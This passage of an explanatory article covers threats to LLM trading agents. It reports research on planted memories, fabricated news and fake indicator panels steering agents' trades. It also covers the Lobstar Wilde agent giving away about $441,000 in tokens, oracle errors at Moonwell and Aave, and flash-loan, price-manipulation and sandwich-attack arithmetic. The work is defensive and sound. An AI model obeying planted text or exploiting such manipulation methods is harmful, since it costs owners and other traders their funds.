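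Planted memories can also lie dormant for a long time. In *Trojan Hippo Bench*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) planted one in an email assistant, ran 100 harmless sessions and then raised a sensitive topic. The assistant leaked the user's data in 80% to 100% of cases with Gemini 3.1 Pro and in 15% to 85% with GPT-5-mini, depending on the type of memory. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that attacks succeeded in 87.5% of test cases on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and in 71.4% on Anthropic's Claude Code SDK with Sonnet 4.6. In both studies the attackers had optimised their text beforehand, so the rates show what a determined attacker can do but are little help in estimating how often an ordinary agent would face one.

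Fabricated news raises a different problem, because it contains no instruction for the model to refuse. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, tested an agent that traded 15 American stocks using GPT-4o-mini. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the agent's decision or the size of its order. Injected instructions succeeded 14% of the time and fabricated information 62%. The rate for instructions was probably low partly because the agent could only buy, sell or hold, so an attacker had no recipient to change.

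Stronger models gave only limited protection. On a selection of the strongest attacks, GPT-5 changed its decision in 45% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every fabricated item labelled as adversarial, but changed its decision 46% of the time when the same items appeared as ordinary headlines, as real fake news would. Diluting the feed didn't help either. In a test on three stocks, one false item still succeeded among 240 ordinary headlines. Having several agents debate the decision left the attacks' success rate at 74%. Having analyst agents report to a single trader cut it to 9%, though all of them read the same feed.

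A false story about a thinly traded token is particularly dangerous for a crypto trader. Patlan and colleagues describe how an attacker could use many fake accounts to talk up a token, then sell it to the agents that respond by buying. Those agents would then own a nearly worthless token, even though the purchases stayed within all their limits.

### Lobstar Wilde

The agent Lobstar Wilde lost funds without being attacked. Its developer, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, described the loss in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written under the name pashpashpash. In February 2026 he gave the agent, which ran on OpenClaw, an X account, a wallet with $50,000 in SOL, and permission to do as it liked. Strangers created the LOBSTAR token and gave the agent's wallet 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens.

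The agent could edit the file that described its identity, and did so as it read books. After reading one about squandering wealth, it began giving a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR to people who begged for money on X. The book had changed how the agent spent money, even though its author wasn't trying to influence a trading agent.

The session then crashed because the name of a tool call exceeded a 200-character limit and the model's provider rejected the whole conversation. OpenClaw normally prompts an agent to save important facts before it compresses a long conversation, but a crash skips that step. Pash had to start a new session. The identity file and notes were still on disk, but the agent had never written down that it held 52 million LOBSTAR. Pash told it to read the old transcripts to catch up. It reconstructed its habit of buying tokens for beggars from them, but not the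 state of its wallet.

Soon afterwards, a man on X asked for 4 SOL, about $320, for his uncle's tetanus treatment. The agent bought about $300 worth of LOBSTAR and checked its balance only after the purchase. It found 52 million tokens, assumed it had just bought them all, and sent him all of them.

Pash put the value at about $450,000. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, the tokens were worth about $441,000 on paper, and the recipient sold them within about fifteen minutes for around $40,000, or 9% of that. A sale that large pushes the price down, as it did with the DRB from Grok's wallet. Ignoring fees, selling ten times as many tokens as an x · y = k pool holds yields one eleventh of their quoted value.

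Some press reports explain the transfer differently. Gadget Review's *Epic Crypto Fail* attributes it to a decimal error that turned 52,439 tokens, supposedly worth 4 SOL, into 52.4 million. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) says the agent misread the request. The decimal explanation fits the numbers badly, because at the price implied by the $441,000 figure, 52,439 tokens were worth about $440, not $320. A misplaced decimal point would also have matched the wallet's entire balance only by coincidence, whereas under Pash's explanation the agent would have sent exactly that amount. His account is also the only one from someone with access to the agent's logs, although nobody else appears to have checked them.

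### Checks to build around the model

The easiest protection against this kind of mistake is to read balances from the blockchain before and after every action. Lobstar Wilde would have seen that its $300 bought about 35,000 tokens and that it already held the other 52 million. In the running example, the agent reads 33,000 USDC and 9 ETH before the purchase, and 30,000 USDC and 9.9901 ETH afterwards. If the change doesn't match the order, the software should stop before the next trade. The same check catches a failed purchase that the agent would otherwise log as a success. After a crash, the agent should rebuild its record of its holdings from the chain, never from old conversations.

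Comparing wallet balances before and after a trade can give the wrong amount received, because somebody else may send tokens to the wallet between the two readings. Taking the amount from the record of the trade itself is safer. The software has to identify tokens by contract address, because anyone can create a token with a familiar name. A data provider may return an old balance, and a layer-2 balance may depend on a transaction that isn't yet final. Even a correct balance doesn't show what the owner owes to a lender or which allowances are still open.

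Code should calculate the amounts the agent trades or sends. The model can propose to spend $300, and ordinary software can divide that by the price, convert the result into the contract's units and reject anything above a set share of the wallet. Lobstar Wilde's gift would then have been about 35,000 tokens, regardless of its balance. Code also prevents most of the unit-conversion mistakes that Mao and colleagues warn about. It can't check whether the model should have proposed $300, and a false price will produce a wrong amount. An error in the code will recur on every trade until someone notices.

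Each stored memory should carry a record of its source. Mao and colleagues propose a tag with the origin, the time and a fingerprint of the surrounding text, along with expiry dates and regular audits against the blockchain. The software must write the tag, because an attacker who can write text that passes for the agent's own history can also fake a tag. An audit can expose an invented payment, but it can't disprove a false claim about what the owner wants, such as sending all transfers to a new address.

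Das and colleagues measured how such rules affected an email assistant. One rule stopped the assistant from saving anything to memory from a session in which it had read outside text. This cut the attack's success rate to between 0% and 5%, but with one common type of memory and Gemini 3.1 Pro, average performance on normal tasks fell from 99% to 71%. A stricter rule labelled memories that came from outside text and stopped the assistant from sending anything in a session in which it had read outside text or retrieved a labelled memory. No attack succeeded, but the assistant could no longer read an email and answer it, just as a trading agent under that rule could not read the news and trade on it.

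Das and colleagues also note that their guarantee fails if an agent copies outside text into memory without the text's label. Yang and colleagues found that planted text was copied into other memories in all five systems they tested. In one of these systems, A-MEM, 63% of the later sessions that retrieved refined hostile text retrieved at least one of these copies. Deleting the original entry may therefore leave copies behind. The owner needs labels that carry over to every copy, or a backup from before the attack.

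An owner who wants to trade on news can instead separate reading the news from spending funds, as Sherlock advises. One model reads the news and may return only "buy", "sell" or "hold" for an asset on a fixed list. A separate program that never sees the news sets the amount from the owner's rules and the recipient from the owner's list. Text on a web page then can't put an address into a transaction, because the first model's output can't contain one. Patlan and colleagues point out that a fixed list of recipients is impractical for people who often pay new addresses, and that an attacker may find a way to edit it.

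The split doesn't protect the choice between buying and selling. Wang and Saxena's agent had little else to decide, and fabricated information still changed its orders 62% of the time. A small maximum trade size limits the damage, and confirmation from an independent news source should help, though Wang and Saxena didn't test that. An agent that only restores a portfolio to fixed weights can avoid the problem by not reading news or posts. It still needs balances, which it can check on the chain, and prices, which it has to get from a data source.

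## Choosing which prices the agent believes

A false price can cause a bad trade even when the agent's rule is sound. Some false prices come from attackers who briefly manipulate a market, and others from misconfigured feeds.

### What it costs to double a pool's price

For example, a constant-product pool with 1,000 ETH and 2.5 million USDC quotes 2,500 USDC per ETH. The product of its reserves, k, is 2.5 billion. To raise the quote to 5,000, an attacker pays in about 1.036 million USDC and receives 292.9 ETH, leaving reserves of 707.1 ETH and 3,535,534 USDC. Selling the ETH straight back returns the whole sum minus the pool's fees, which at 0.3% per trade are about $3,100 each way, or $6,200 in all. Both trades fit into one transaction, so a flash loan can supply the million dollars.

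Suppose an agent keeps its money in a vault contract, and anyone can trigger a purchase the agent has scheduled. The vault calculates its slippage limit from the pool's price at that moment. Normally, 25,000 USDC would buy 9.90 ETH. An attacker first buys ETH from the pool, raising the quoted price to 5,000 USDC, and then triggers the vault's purchase. With a 1% tolerance, the vault accepts anything above 4.95 ETH, and it gets 4.96. The attacker then sells their ETH back and collects about $12,500 more than they paid in, twice the cost of the fees. The vault loses about $12,300, and its slippage limit doesn't prevent the loss because it was calculated from the manipulated price.

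Most agents run on a server and read the chain between blocks, after this spike has gone. To fool one of them, the attacker has to leave the pool's price at 5,000 until the next block, which lets arbitrage bots sell ETH into the pool for up to twice its market price. If the bots push the price back to 2,500, the attacker is left with ETH that cost $1,036,000 and is worth $732,000. This raises the cost of the attack from $6,200 to about $303,000.

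An agent's response to the false reading depends on its strategy. A rebalancing agent with 10 ETH and 25,000 USDC is evenly balanced when ETH is at $2,500. At $5,000, it values the portfolio at $75,000 and tries to sell 2.5 ETH for 12,500 USDC. If the pool's price has returned to normal, the sale would bring in only half of that, so the slippage limit cancels it. A trend-following agent that buys because the price has doubled is worse off. It would accept 2 ETH for 10,000 USDC when it should get nearly 4, and a sandwich attacker could exploit that large gap. A price that is too high makes the limit too strict for sales and too loose for purchases, and a price that is too low does the opposite.

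### Averages, medians and oracle networks

A short price spike has little effect on a time-weighted average. At twelve seconds per block, 30 minutes contain 150 blocks. If the price is 5,000 for one block and 2,500 for the rest, the arithmetic average is (149 × 2,500 + 5,000) ÷ 150, or 2,516.67. A geometric average multiplies the 150 prices and takes the 150th root, which gives 2,511.58. Uniswap's version 2 records the data needed for an arithmetic average, and version 3 records the data needed for a geometric one. Both versions use the price that stood between blocks, so a spike that begins and ends in one transaction doesn't affect the average.

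The two averages differ more when the spike is extreme.

| Price during one block of 150 | Change in arithmetic average | Change in geometric average |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (doubled) | +0.67% | +0.46% |
| 40,000 (16 times) | +10.0% | +1.9% |
| 156.25 (one sixteenth) | −0.6% | −1.8% |

Raising the arithmetic average by 10% in a single block would take about 7.5 million USDC in this pool. To raise the geometric average by the same amount, an attacker would have to multiply the price by 1.6 million, which would take about 3.2 billion USDC. The arithmetic average is safer against downward manipulation, since even a price of zero for one block lowers it by only 0.67%.

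Averages are just as slow to register genuine price changes. If ETH falls by 10% and stays there, the arithmetic average has fallen 1% after three minutes and 5% after fifteen. An agent can use the average to check a quote, but it can't expect anyone to trade at that price.

Taking the median price across venues limits the effect of a single outlier. If three venues quote 2,500, 2,503 and 5,000, the mean is 3,334 but the median is 2,503, so an attacker would have to move two of the prices to distort the median. This only works if the venues are independent, so two data services that read the same pool count as one.

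In an oracle network, several operators collect prices, and the network publishes their median on the blockchain. To save gas, a feed typically updates only when the price has moved by a set amount, say half a percent, or after a set time, say an hour. A price that is 50 minutes old may therefore still be good, or the feed may have stopped, and the agent can't tell which from the price alone.

| Source | How an attacker can falsify it | How it fails without an attacker |
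|---|---|---|
| One pool's current price | One large trade, sometimes with borrowed money | Too few trades to keep it in line with the market |
| Time-weighted average | Holding the price away from the market for many blocks | Lags behind real moves |
| Median across venues | Moving more than half of the venues | Venues turn out to share a data source |
| Oracle network | Moving the markets it reads, or corrupting enough operators | Stops updating, or someone configures it wrongly |
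| Exchange feed | Trading on that exchange, or tampering with the connection | Outages under heavy load; quotes in dollars that differ from a dollar token |

Thinly traded tokens stay exposed to price manipulation under every row of the table. Doubling a token's price in an x · y = k pool always requires buying it with dollars equal to 41% of the pool's dollar reserve. In a pool with 20,000 USDC, that means spending about $8,300, of which the attacker loses only about $2,400 if others trade the price all the way back. Often they won't, because the token trades nowhere else and arbitrage bots have no second market to trade against. The price can then stay high for half an hour, and the average rises with it. A median doesn't help when there is only one venue, and an oracle network that reads a thin market will publish the manipulated price.

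Markets for larger tokens can become thin too. During the crash of October 10, 2025, prices for the same token drifted far apart between venues. According to Alea Research's summary of a Moonwell proposal, someone took a flash loan of bitcoin-backed tokens and USDC, posted them as collateral at Moonwell, a lending protocol, and borrowed the smaller tokens VIRTUAL, MORPHO and AERO at the oracle's prices. The loans left about $1.7 million in bad debt. Prices on decentralised exchanges had moved so far from the oracle's that liquidators couldn't unwind the loans at a profit, according to the proposal, which Goverland reproduces. A 30-minute average would have widened that gap.

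### When nobody is attacking the price

Many of the worst price errors are accidental. A feed can go stale, as when oracles kept reporting the old price of the staking token rsETH. Software can also misread the units. Many price feeds use eight decimal places while most Ethereum tokens use eighteen, and confusing the two makes an amount wrong by a factor of ten billion. A contract can also price a token derived from ETH as if it were a different asset.

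Moonwell had two such failures in four months. On November 4, 2025, an oracle feed reported that one wrsETH, a wrapped form of rsETH, was worth about 1.65 million ETH, or $5.8 billion. An attacker was borrowing against it within 30 seconds, and the protocol was left with almost $3.7 million in bad debt, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction*. The attacker didn't cause the false price but profited from it faster than a person could have reacted.

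The second failure began at 6:01 pm UTC on February 15, 2026, when Moonwell activated an oracle change that its token holders had approved. The change affected the pricing of cbETH, Coinbase's staking token, which was worth about 1.12 ETH. The correct dollar price, roughly $2,200, is that ratio multiplied by the price of ETH. The new configuration left out the multiplication and used the ratio itself as the dollar price, so Moonwell valued cbETH at $1.12.

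Suppose a borrower had 1 cbETH as collateral and a debt of $1,000. At the wrong price, the contract classified the loan as severely undercollateralized. A liquidation bot could repay about a dollar of the debt and take a token worth $2,200, leaving $999 of debt with no collateral behind it, so the error hurt both borrowers and lenders. Bots seized 1,096 cbETH, worth about $2.4 million, according to CoinDesk's *Moonwell's $1.12 nightmare* (2026), and the bad debt was nearly $1.8 million. Moonwell cut the limits on the market within minutes, but correcting the price required a governance vote and a compulsory delay. In its report on Moonwell's recovery plan, which does not blame the borrowers, The Cryptonomist (2026) puts the number affected at 181 and their net losses at about $2.68 million.

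The evidence doesn't establish whether an AI model or a person wrote the faulty code, although the case became known as a failure of AI-written code. Rekt's *Moonwell* reports that the commit containing the error lists Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author, and that the change passed human review, an AI review and the governance vote. The security auditor who first blamed Claude later softened his criticism and said that even a senior developer could have made the mistake, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*. He still faulted the project's testing. OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026) lists the event as an AI incident, but its summary is machine-generated and adds no evidence about the cause. Whoever wrote the code, a test comparing the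 new price with the old one would have shown a fall of 99.95%.

The error at Aave, a larger lending protocol, was much smaller and harder to spot. The collateral was wstETH, a token whose value in staked ETH grows slowly as staking rewards build up. Aave caps that exchange rate to stop an attacker from inflating it. The contract stores a past rate with its date and limits how much the rate can grow from there. On March 10, 2026, a new automated system run by the risk-management firm Chaos Labs updated the cap for the first time.

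According to the firm's *Post-Mortem*, the system was supposed to store the rate from seven days earlier, about 1.2282. But the contract still held 1.1572 and allows a rise of at most 3% every three days, so the stored rate reached only 1.1919. The date had no such limit and moved to seven days earlier as planned. A week's growth from 1.1919 gave a cap of 1.1939, while the real rate was about 1.229. Aave therefore valued the collateral 2.85% too low.

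Many of the borrowers were using a mode that permits very large loans when the prices of the collateral and the debt normally move together, so underpricing of 2.85% was enough to expose them to liquidation. Aave measures a loan's safety by its health factor, the amount of debt the collateral supports divided by the actual debt, and loans with a health factor below 1.0288 could now be liquidated. Liquidators took 10,938 wstETH, worth about $26 million, from 34 accounts. Aave had no bad debt, but the borrowers lost about 512 ETH, of which 383 came from the underpricing and the rest from liquidation bonuses. TokenLogic's *[Direct To AIP] wstETH CAPO Oracle Incident User Reimbursement* (2026) proposed repaying them in full. Recoveries later reduced the cost to Aave's treasury to about 317 ETH.

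Aave's advisers disagree about the cause. Chaos Labs blames the configuration of the contracts, not the design of its oracle. LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem* blames the automated system, because the contract's 3% limit was known and fixed. LlamaRisk's argument is stronger, since software that proposes a change should check what the contract will accept. LlamaRisk also points out that simulating the update, or comparing the resulting cap with the live rate, would have exposed the error. In its reply, Chaos Labs promised to add that comparison and explained that the stored rate had not been updated for more than a year. In normal use, the needed change would have been far below 3%.

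A cap can also become unsafe if it isn't updated. In a separate proposal, LlamaRisk warned that old snapshots had let several of Aave's caps drift well above the real rates, too high to stop an inflated price. There is no easy automatic safeguard either. Some Aave users suggested pausing liquidations whenever a price drops oddly, but Chaos Labs replied that the cap sometimes has to be below the reported rate to reject a manipulated one.

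These cases show that an agent that borrows has to watch both the market price and the lender's own price, because the lender's contract uses the latter to determine when to liquidate.

### What false data does to LLM traders

Trading software was vulnerable to false data long before language models. *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020) showed that small, hard-to-notice changes to a stream of stock prices could steer bots built on three kinds of prediction model other than LLMs. LLM agents have the same weakness with numbers, and text can mislead them as well.

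*TradeTrap* contains the most direct test of false prices. It replayed a month of American stock prices to agents that started with $5,000. A compromised data tool showed one agent that Microsoft had fallen by 61% to $200 and Apple by 60% to $100. The agent treated these as bargain prices and spent 78% of its cash on five Microsoft shares and nine Apple shares. It never questioned why two of the world's largest companies had each fallen by about 60% on the same day. The next day the tool reported normal prices, and the agent sold everything to lock in a profit. A day later it mistakenly treated the Apple shares as still in its portfolio and did nothing. At market prices the shares it bought would have cost about $4,800, roughly twice the cash it had, and in a real market a limit order at the false price would have gone unfilled.

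In a second test, *TradeTrap* faked the news but not the prices. An agent that chose its own steps earned 7.8% over the month without news, 11.6% with real news and 5.3% when fake stories were added. An agent with a fixed sequence of steps earned 5.8% with fake news, which *TradeTrap* presents as close to its normal result. But that type of agent earned only about 1% in runs without an attack elsewhere in the study, so the test can't show that a fixed sequence resists fake news. The simulation also left out fees and slippage, which would have reduced returns most for the agents that traded most often.

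*AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on a trading agent using Bitcoin prices from 60 days in spring 2023. The attack software made small edits to real news, such as changing a figure or reversing a cause, and learned from which edits had worked. It changed the agent's decision on 16 of the 60 days, but the agent's return only fell from 23.5% to 22.3%. Three cruder attacks raised the return, in one case to 52.7%. The full attack also altered the agent's prompt to make it overconfident or fearful, which someone who can only publish news couldn't do. Without the prompt changes, the attack changed 14 decisions. When the agent also received a summary of recent price history, the full attack changed 11. Checking the news against market data evidently helps, but it didn't stop most of the successful attacks.

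Tampering with headlines on a single day can lower a trading agent's annual returns. Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, simulated 14 months of trading by a system that combined price forecasts with a language model's reading of headlines. On one day they either replaced letters in a company's name with identical-looking ones from another alphabet, so that the system no longer linked the story to the stock, or hid text that reversed the headline's meaning. Annual returns fell by up to 17.7 percentage points, and by 3.67 on average according to the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026). The system still made money, so its owner would have had little reason to look for an attack.

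Wang and Saxena's tests of fabricated news, described earlier, help explain why returns are a poor measure. They ran their agent for two months on six stocks with $10,000 of its own money and $10,000 in credit. Constant false good news left it $1,309 better off on average than unaltered data did, mostly because one stock, Micron, soared. Constant false bad news cost it $309. The attacker controlled the direction of the trades, but whether they made money depended on the market. The false good news also deepened the largest fall in the account's value by 7.9 percentage points on average, a risk the owner had not chosen.

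They also pasted in fake panels of technical indicators, the statistics that traders derive from past prices. These changed the decision in 91% of cases when the agent would otherwise have held, but in only 12% when it would have bought, because real indicators in the same prompt already supported buying. On a smaller set of stocks, GPT-4o ignored the fake panel every time, but the newer GPT-5 followed it in 60% of cases. An agent should therefore never take numbers from text, since code can fetch the prices and compute the indicators.

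The models' judgment of what is credible cannot replace checking. In Wang and Saxena's tests, a false report of a chief executive's arrest worked every time, but it never worked after they removed either its source or its urgent wording. An attacker can easily include both. Sua, Dong and colleagues found in *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (2026) that planted social-media posts can also spread from one agent to the next within a trading team, though a suitable team structure and coordinator prompt reduced the effect.

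*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 15 academic trading systems and found none that both verified where a report came from and compared it with other sources. Three recent models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, sold a whole position after one fake headline. All of these experiments used stocks or Bitcoin in replayed or simulated markets. No one has measured how often an LLM agent would act on the price in a manipulated DeFi pool, though the arithmetic above shows how much it would lose.

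### Accepting or refusing a price

Ordinary code should check whether a price is good enough to trade on, and the model should receive only prices that pass. For ETH, the procedure could work as follows.

1. Collect prices from sources that fail in different ways, such as an oracle network, an exchange feed and the pool's 30-minute average. Find out where each gets its data. For a derived token such as cbETH, fetch the ratio and the price of ETH separately and multiply them.
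2. Discard old readings. An exchange quote might expire after ten seconds. An oracle price needs a limit slightly longer than the feed's scheduled interval, because a shorter one would reject good prices in a quiet market.
3. Compare each reading with the last accepted price. A change of more than, say, 20% should stop the agent until a person has looked. This would have caught cbETH at $1.12 and wrsETH at $5.8 billion.
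4. Measure the disagreement. Arbitrage bots leave a pool alone while the gap is smaller than its 0.3% fee, and an oracle may lag by 0.5%, so honest sources can differ by 0.8% on a calm day. A maximum of 2% leaves some room. It would also have flagged the 2.85% error at Aave, which a 3% maximum would have let through.
5. Set the slippage limit from the accepted price, never from the pool in which the agent is about to trade.
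6. If fewer than two independent sources remain, or they disagree by too much, don't trade.

The last rule will often keep the agent from ever trading a thinly traded token. An owner who wants the token anyway can cap the position at an amount they could afford to lose. Wang and Saxena propose a similar rule for news, where the agent would need stronger evidence to make a larger change in its position, but they haven't tested it.

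Refusing to trade costs the most when prices move fast. Suppose ETH falls steadily from 2,500 to 2,250 in ten minutes. The 30-minute average is still about 2,458, which is 9% above the market, so a 2% limit on the gap between prices blocks every trade. If the agent wanted to sell 10 ETH and the price reaches 2,100 before the sources agree again, the wait has cost $1,500. A 10% limit would have allowed the sale, but would also let an attacker take nearly a tenth of any trade. It is better to drop the average in fast markets and require the oracle and a second exchange to agree, although both can lag or go offline in a crash. An arbitrage agent has a harder problem because it trades on price differences between venues, so it needs a reference price from outside the two involved.

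Waiting is also risky for an agent with a loan, since the lender can liquidate its collateral in the meantime. The rule against trading should therefore still let the agent repay debt with USDC already in its wallet. It doesn't need to know the price of ETH to do this, so it can repay even when every price source disagrees. A borrower who had used such a reserve to keep the health factor above 1.03 would not have been liquidated in the Aave error. At Moonwell, where the price fell by 99.95% in one step, only a borrower with almost no debt would have been safe.

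## Rebalancing a portfolio

Even with good prices, an agent can lose money by trading too often, in too large an order, or at a time others can predict. Whether it is restoring a portfolio to its target weights or moving deposits to a lender that pays more, it has to decide when to act, how much to move, where to trade and whether to split the order.

### When to act and how much to move

The simplest trigger for rebalancing is a date, such as the first of each month, though the portfolio may barely have drifted by then, or may have drifted weeks earlier. With a threshold, the agent trades when price changes push an asset's share of the portfolio past a set limit. For example, an agent might hold 10 ETH and 25,000 USDC, with ETH at $2,500, and trade when either half reaches 55% of the total. ETH has to rise 22%, to $3,056, or fall 18%, to $2,045, before the agent trades. With a threshold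 of 51%, a rise of 4% is enough, and ETH can rise that much in a day. An agent can also trade on a forecast, but this trigger is the most likely to fire for no good reason, because an LLM may answer the same question differently an hour later.

Whatever the trigger, a move has to earn back its cost. Moving $100,000 from a lender paying 4% a year to one paying 5% earns an extra $1,000 a year, or $2.74 a day. If the move costs $40 in gas and slippage, it pays for itself in about 15 days, provided the difference in rates lasts that long. If the agent later has to move the money back at the same cost, breaking even takes about 29 days. Smaller accounts need cheaper moves. The average Giza agent mentioned earlier held about $230, so its move would have to cost no more than nine cents to pay for itself in 15 days.

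Noisy lending rates lead a careless agent to churn, moving funds too often. Suppose two lenders alternate daily between 4% and 5%, so that one is always higher but both average 4.5%. An agent that always follows the higher rate earns $411 in a month but spends $1,200 on moves, whereas it would have earned $370 by staying put. Comparing weekly averages removes most of these false signals, and a minimum holding period limits the losses from the rest. Churning can also be a sign of tampering, as with the agent in *TradeTrap* whose prompt had been altered.

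How much an agent should trade when it rebalances depends on whether gas or slippage costs more. Gas costs about the same for any size of trade, so if it is the larger cost, the agent should trade rarely and return all the way to its target. Slippage costs grow faster than the order size, so if they are larger, it is cheaper to trade only as far as the edge of the permitted range.

Slippage also affects where and how quickly the agent should trade. Suppose it spends 100,000 USDC on ETH in the last section's pool of 1,000 ETH and 2.5 million USDC. At the quoted price of 2,500 it would get 40 ETH, but its own order moves the price, so it gets 38.46 and loses about $3,850, ignoring the pool's fee. Splitting the order equally between two such pools roughly halves the loss. Ten hourly orders of 10,000 USDC cut it to about $400, if arbitrage bots bring the price back to 2,500 each time. Ten orders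 in immediate succession save nothing, because the bots have no time to restore the price. But spreading the purchase over hours means paying ten gas fees, risking a rise in the price of ETH in the meantime, and creating a pattern that other traders can spot.

### The sandwich, and three protections

If the agent sends the whole order to Ethereum's public queue, an attacker can read it and buy first. By spending 250,000 USDC, the attacker gets 90.9 ETH and leaves the pool with 909.1 ETH and 2.75 million USDC. The agent's 100,000 USDC then buys 31.9 ETH instead of 38.5, a shortfall worth about $16,400. The attacker then sells the 90.9 ETH for roughly 267,600 USDC, a gain of $17,600 before about $1,550 in pool fees.

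A slippage limit of 0.5% would have cancelled the purchase, because the agent would have accepted no less than 38.27 ETH. But attackers simulate the whole sequence before sending it, so they can choose a first purchase small enough to stay within the limit. A first purchase of 6,400 USDC would reduce the agent's output to exactly 38.27 ETH, a loss of about $480. The limit therefore caps the loss at 0.5%. A tighter limit would reduce the loss from each attack but cancel more trades that no one is attacking, leaving the portfolio off its target.

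The limit should also be based on the market price. A limit half a percent below that price requires at least 39.8 ETH, which this pool can't deliver for an order of this size, so the agent has to allow separately for its own slippage or split the order. Basing the limit on the pool's own quote would avoid this problem, but it would also let through a manipulated price, as with the vault in the last section. DL News reported an accidental $50 million swap that returned $37,000, which any limit based on a market price would have cancelled.

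Private submission hides the order until it is in a block. The agent sends the signed transaction to a service that forwards it only to selected block builders, the firms that assemble most Ethereum blocks. If those builders produce half of all blocks, the order waits 24 seconds on average instead of 12. The agent has to trust the service and the builders not to trade on what they see. Some services release an order to the public queue if it has waited too long, so the agent still needs a slippage limit.

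In an order auction, the agent signs an offer such as "100,000 USDC for at least 39 ETH", and professional traders compete to fill it from pools, exchanges or their own holdings. The traders usually pay the gas, so an unfilled order typically costs the agent nothing. The auction can take seconds to minutes. With only one bidder, the agent may get little more than its minimum, and if ETH rises while the order is open, nobody will fill it. For a monthly rebalancing, the better price is usually worth the wait. An agent that must sell quickly to repay a loan may do better with a private transaction.

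### Rebalancing that others can predict

None of these protections helps much if traders know about an order before the agent places it. If a fund always buys at noon on the first of the month, traders can buy at eleven. They can also predict orders triggered by a price threshold. Anyone can see on the blockchain that the agent holds 10 ETH and 25,000 USDC and, after watching a few trades, work out that it will sell ETH when the price reaches $3,056. Because they trade before the agent calculates its slippage limit, the agent bases that limit on a price they have already moved. This would have little effect in a market as large as ETH's, but it can be expensive in a thinly traded token. To make its orders harder to predict, an agent can randomly vary their times and amounts within a range.

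An x · y = k pool trades by a rule in public code. The rule keeps the values of its two tokens equal, so the pool is in effect a portfolio that rebalances to half and half, with arbitrage bots making the trades. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 ETH and 2.5 million USDC, and the market price of ETH jumps from 2,500 to 2,750 USDC. The bots buy 46.5 ETH from the pool for about 122,000 USDC. A fund selling the same ETH at the new market price would have received about 128,000 USDC. *Automated Market Making and Loss-Versus-Rebalancing* (2022) calls this difference, about $6,000 here, loss-versus-rebalancing.

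This loss builds up even when the price ends where it began. If ETH falls back to 2,500, the bots sell the 46.5 ETH back to the pool for the same 122,000 USDC, about $5,700 more than the ETH is then worth. The pool holds what it held at the start, plus some $730 in fees, while the fund trading at market prices would have gained $11,600. *Modeling Loss-Versus-Rebalancing in Automated Market Makers via Continuous-Installment Options* (2025) compares depositing in a pool to selling options, since depositors let others trade at an old price whenever it suits them. A real fund would also pay trading costs, so the comparison makes pools look somewhat worse than they are. *Rebalancing-versus-Rebalancing* (2024) aims to make it more realistic.

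One remedy is to sell bots the right to the arbitrage. *An Automated Market Maker Minimizing Loss-Versus-Rebalancing* (McMenamin, Daza and Mazorra, 2022) proposes a pool called Diamond, in which block producers effectively auction this right and the pool keeps most of the proceeds. Like order auctions, this relies on competition between bidders, in this case arbitrageurs.

Some funds run as pools whose target weights change. To buy ETH, such a pool might raise ETH's target weight from 50% to 51%. The pool's ETH price then rises from $2,500 to $2,602, and bots sell it ETH until its price matches the market again. Buying this way costs the example pool about $1,000 more than buying at the market price. Spreading the change over ten equal steps cuts the extra cost to about $100.

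Large weight changes also expose the pool to manipulation across several blocks, which Willetts and Harrington studied in a paper that *Rebalancing-versus-Rebalancing* cites. Suppose a trader pushes the pool's quote to 5,000 at the end of one block and trades back at the start of the next, after the weight has changed by a full point. The pool loses about $35,500, and the trader pays about $6,400 in fees. The trader needs a million dollars of their own, because a flash loan can't span two blocks, and enough control over both blocks to keep arbitrage bots out. If the weight changed by a tenth of a point instead, the pool would lose about $3,500, which is less than the fees, so the attack would be unprofitable.

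### Chasing lending yields

An agent that moves deposits to the highest rate may put them at risk. Lending markets raise their rates as utilisation, the share of deposits lent out, goes up. An agent that looks only at the rate can't tell whether utilisation rose because borrowers have good uses for the money, because other depositors are leaving, or because borrowers have found a way to avoid repaying.

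When all the funds in a lending market are lent out, depositors can't withdraw until someone repays a loan or makes a new deposit. *When the Peg Breaks* (Li and Xu, 2026) reports that the interest rate in such a market on the Morpho protocol can climb to 800% a year. At that rate debt doubles about every month, and borrowers who owe more than their collateral is worth have no reason to repay. An agent that ranks markets by interest rate would still rank this one first.

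Many agents and people deposit through vaults, which are contracts that spread deposits across several lending markets chosen by a manager called a curator. If a vault makes a loss, the first depositors to withdraw avoid it. Suppose a vault with $10 million in deposits has lost $1 million and has $2 million available for withdrawal. The average loss is 10%, but whoever withdraws the first $2 million loses nothing, and everyone else loses 12.5%. Depositors therefore have good reason to withdraw at the first rumour. They may have little other information, because users lack a clear view of each vault's risks, as *Institutionalizing risk curation in decentralized credit* (2025) points out.

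### Stream Finance's xUSD

Stream Finance issued xUSD, a token that was meant to hold its dollar value while earning a return. Entropy Advisors' *Stream Finance (XUSD) Situation and Impact Assessment* describes Stream as a tokenised hedge fund that repeatedly deposited xUSD in lending markets and borrowed dollar tokens against it. The yield was a suspiciously flat 15%, according to Coinspeaker's *Stream Finance Freezes Withdrawals After $93M Loss Amid Fraud Concerns*. An agent that favours steady returns would have rated xUSD more highly because of that flat yield.

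On November 4, 2025, Stream said that an outside fund manager had lost about $93 million, and it froze withdrawals. Within a day, xUSD fell from $1.26 to as low as $0.16, according to Omelchenko's *How Stream Finance's Collapse Exposed DeFi's Looping Yield Bubble*. Stream's founders later alleged in a lawsuit that the manager had used the money to cover personal losses, DL News reports in *Stream Finance founders sue business partner*.

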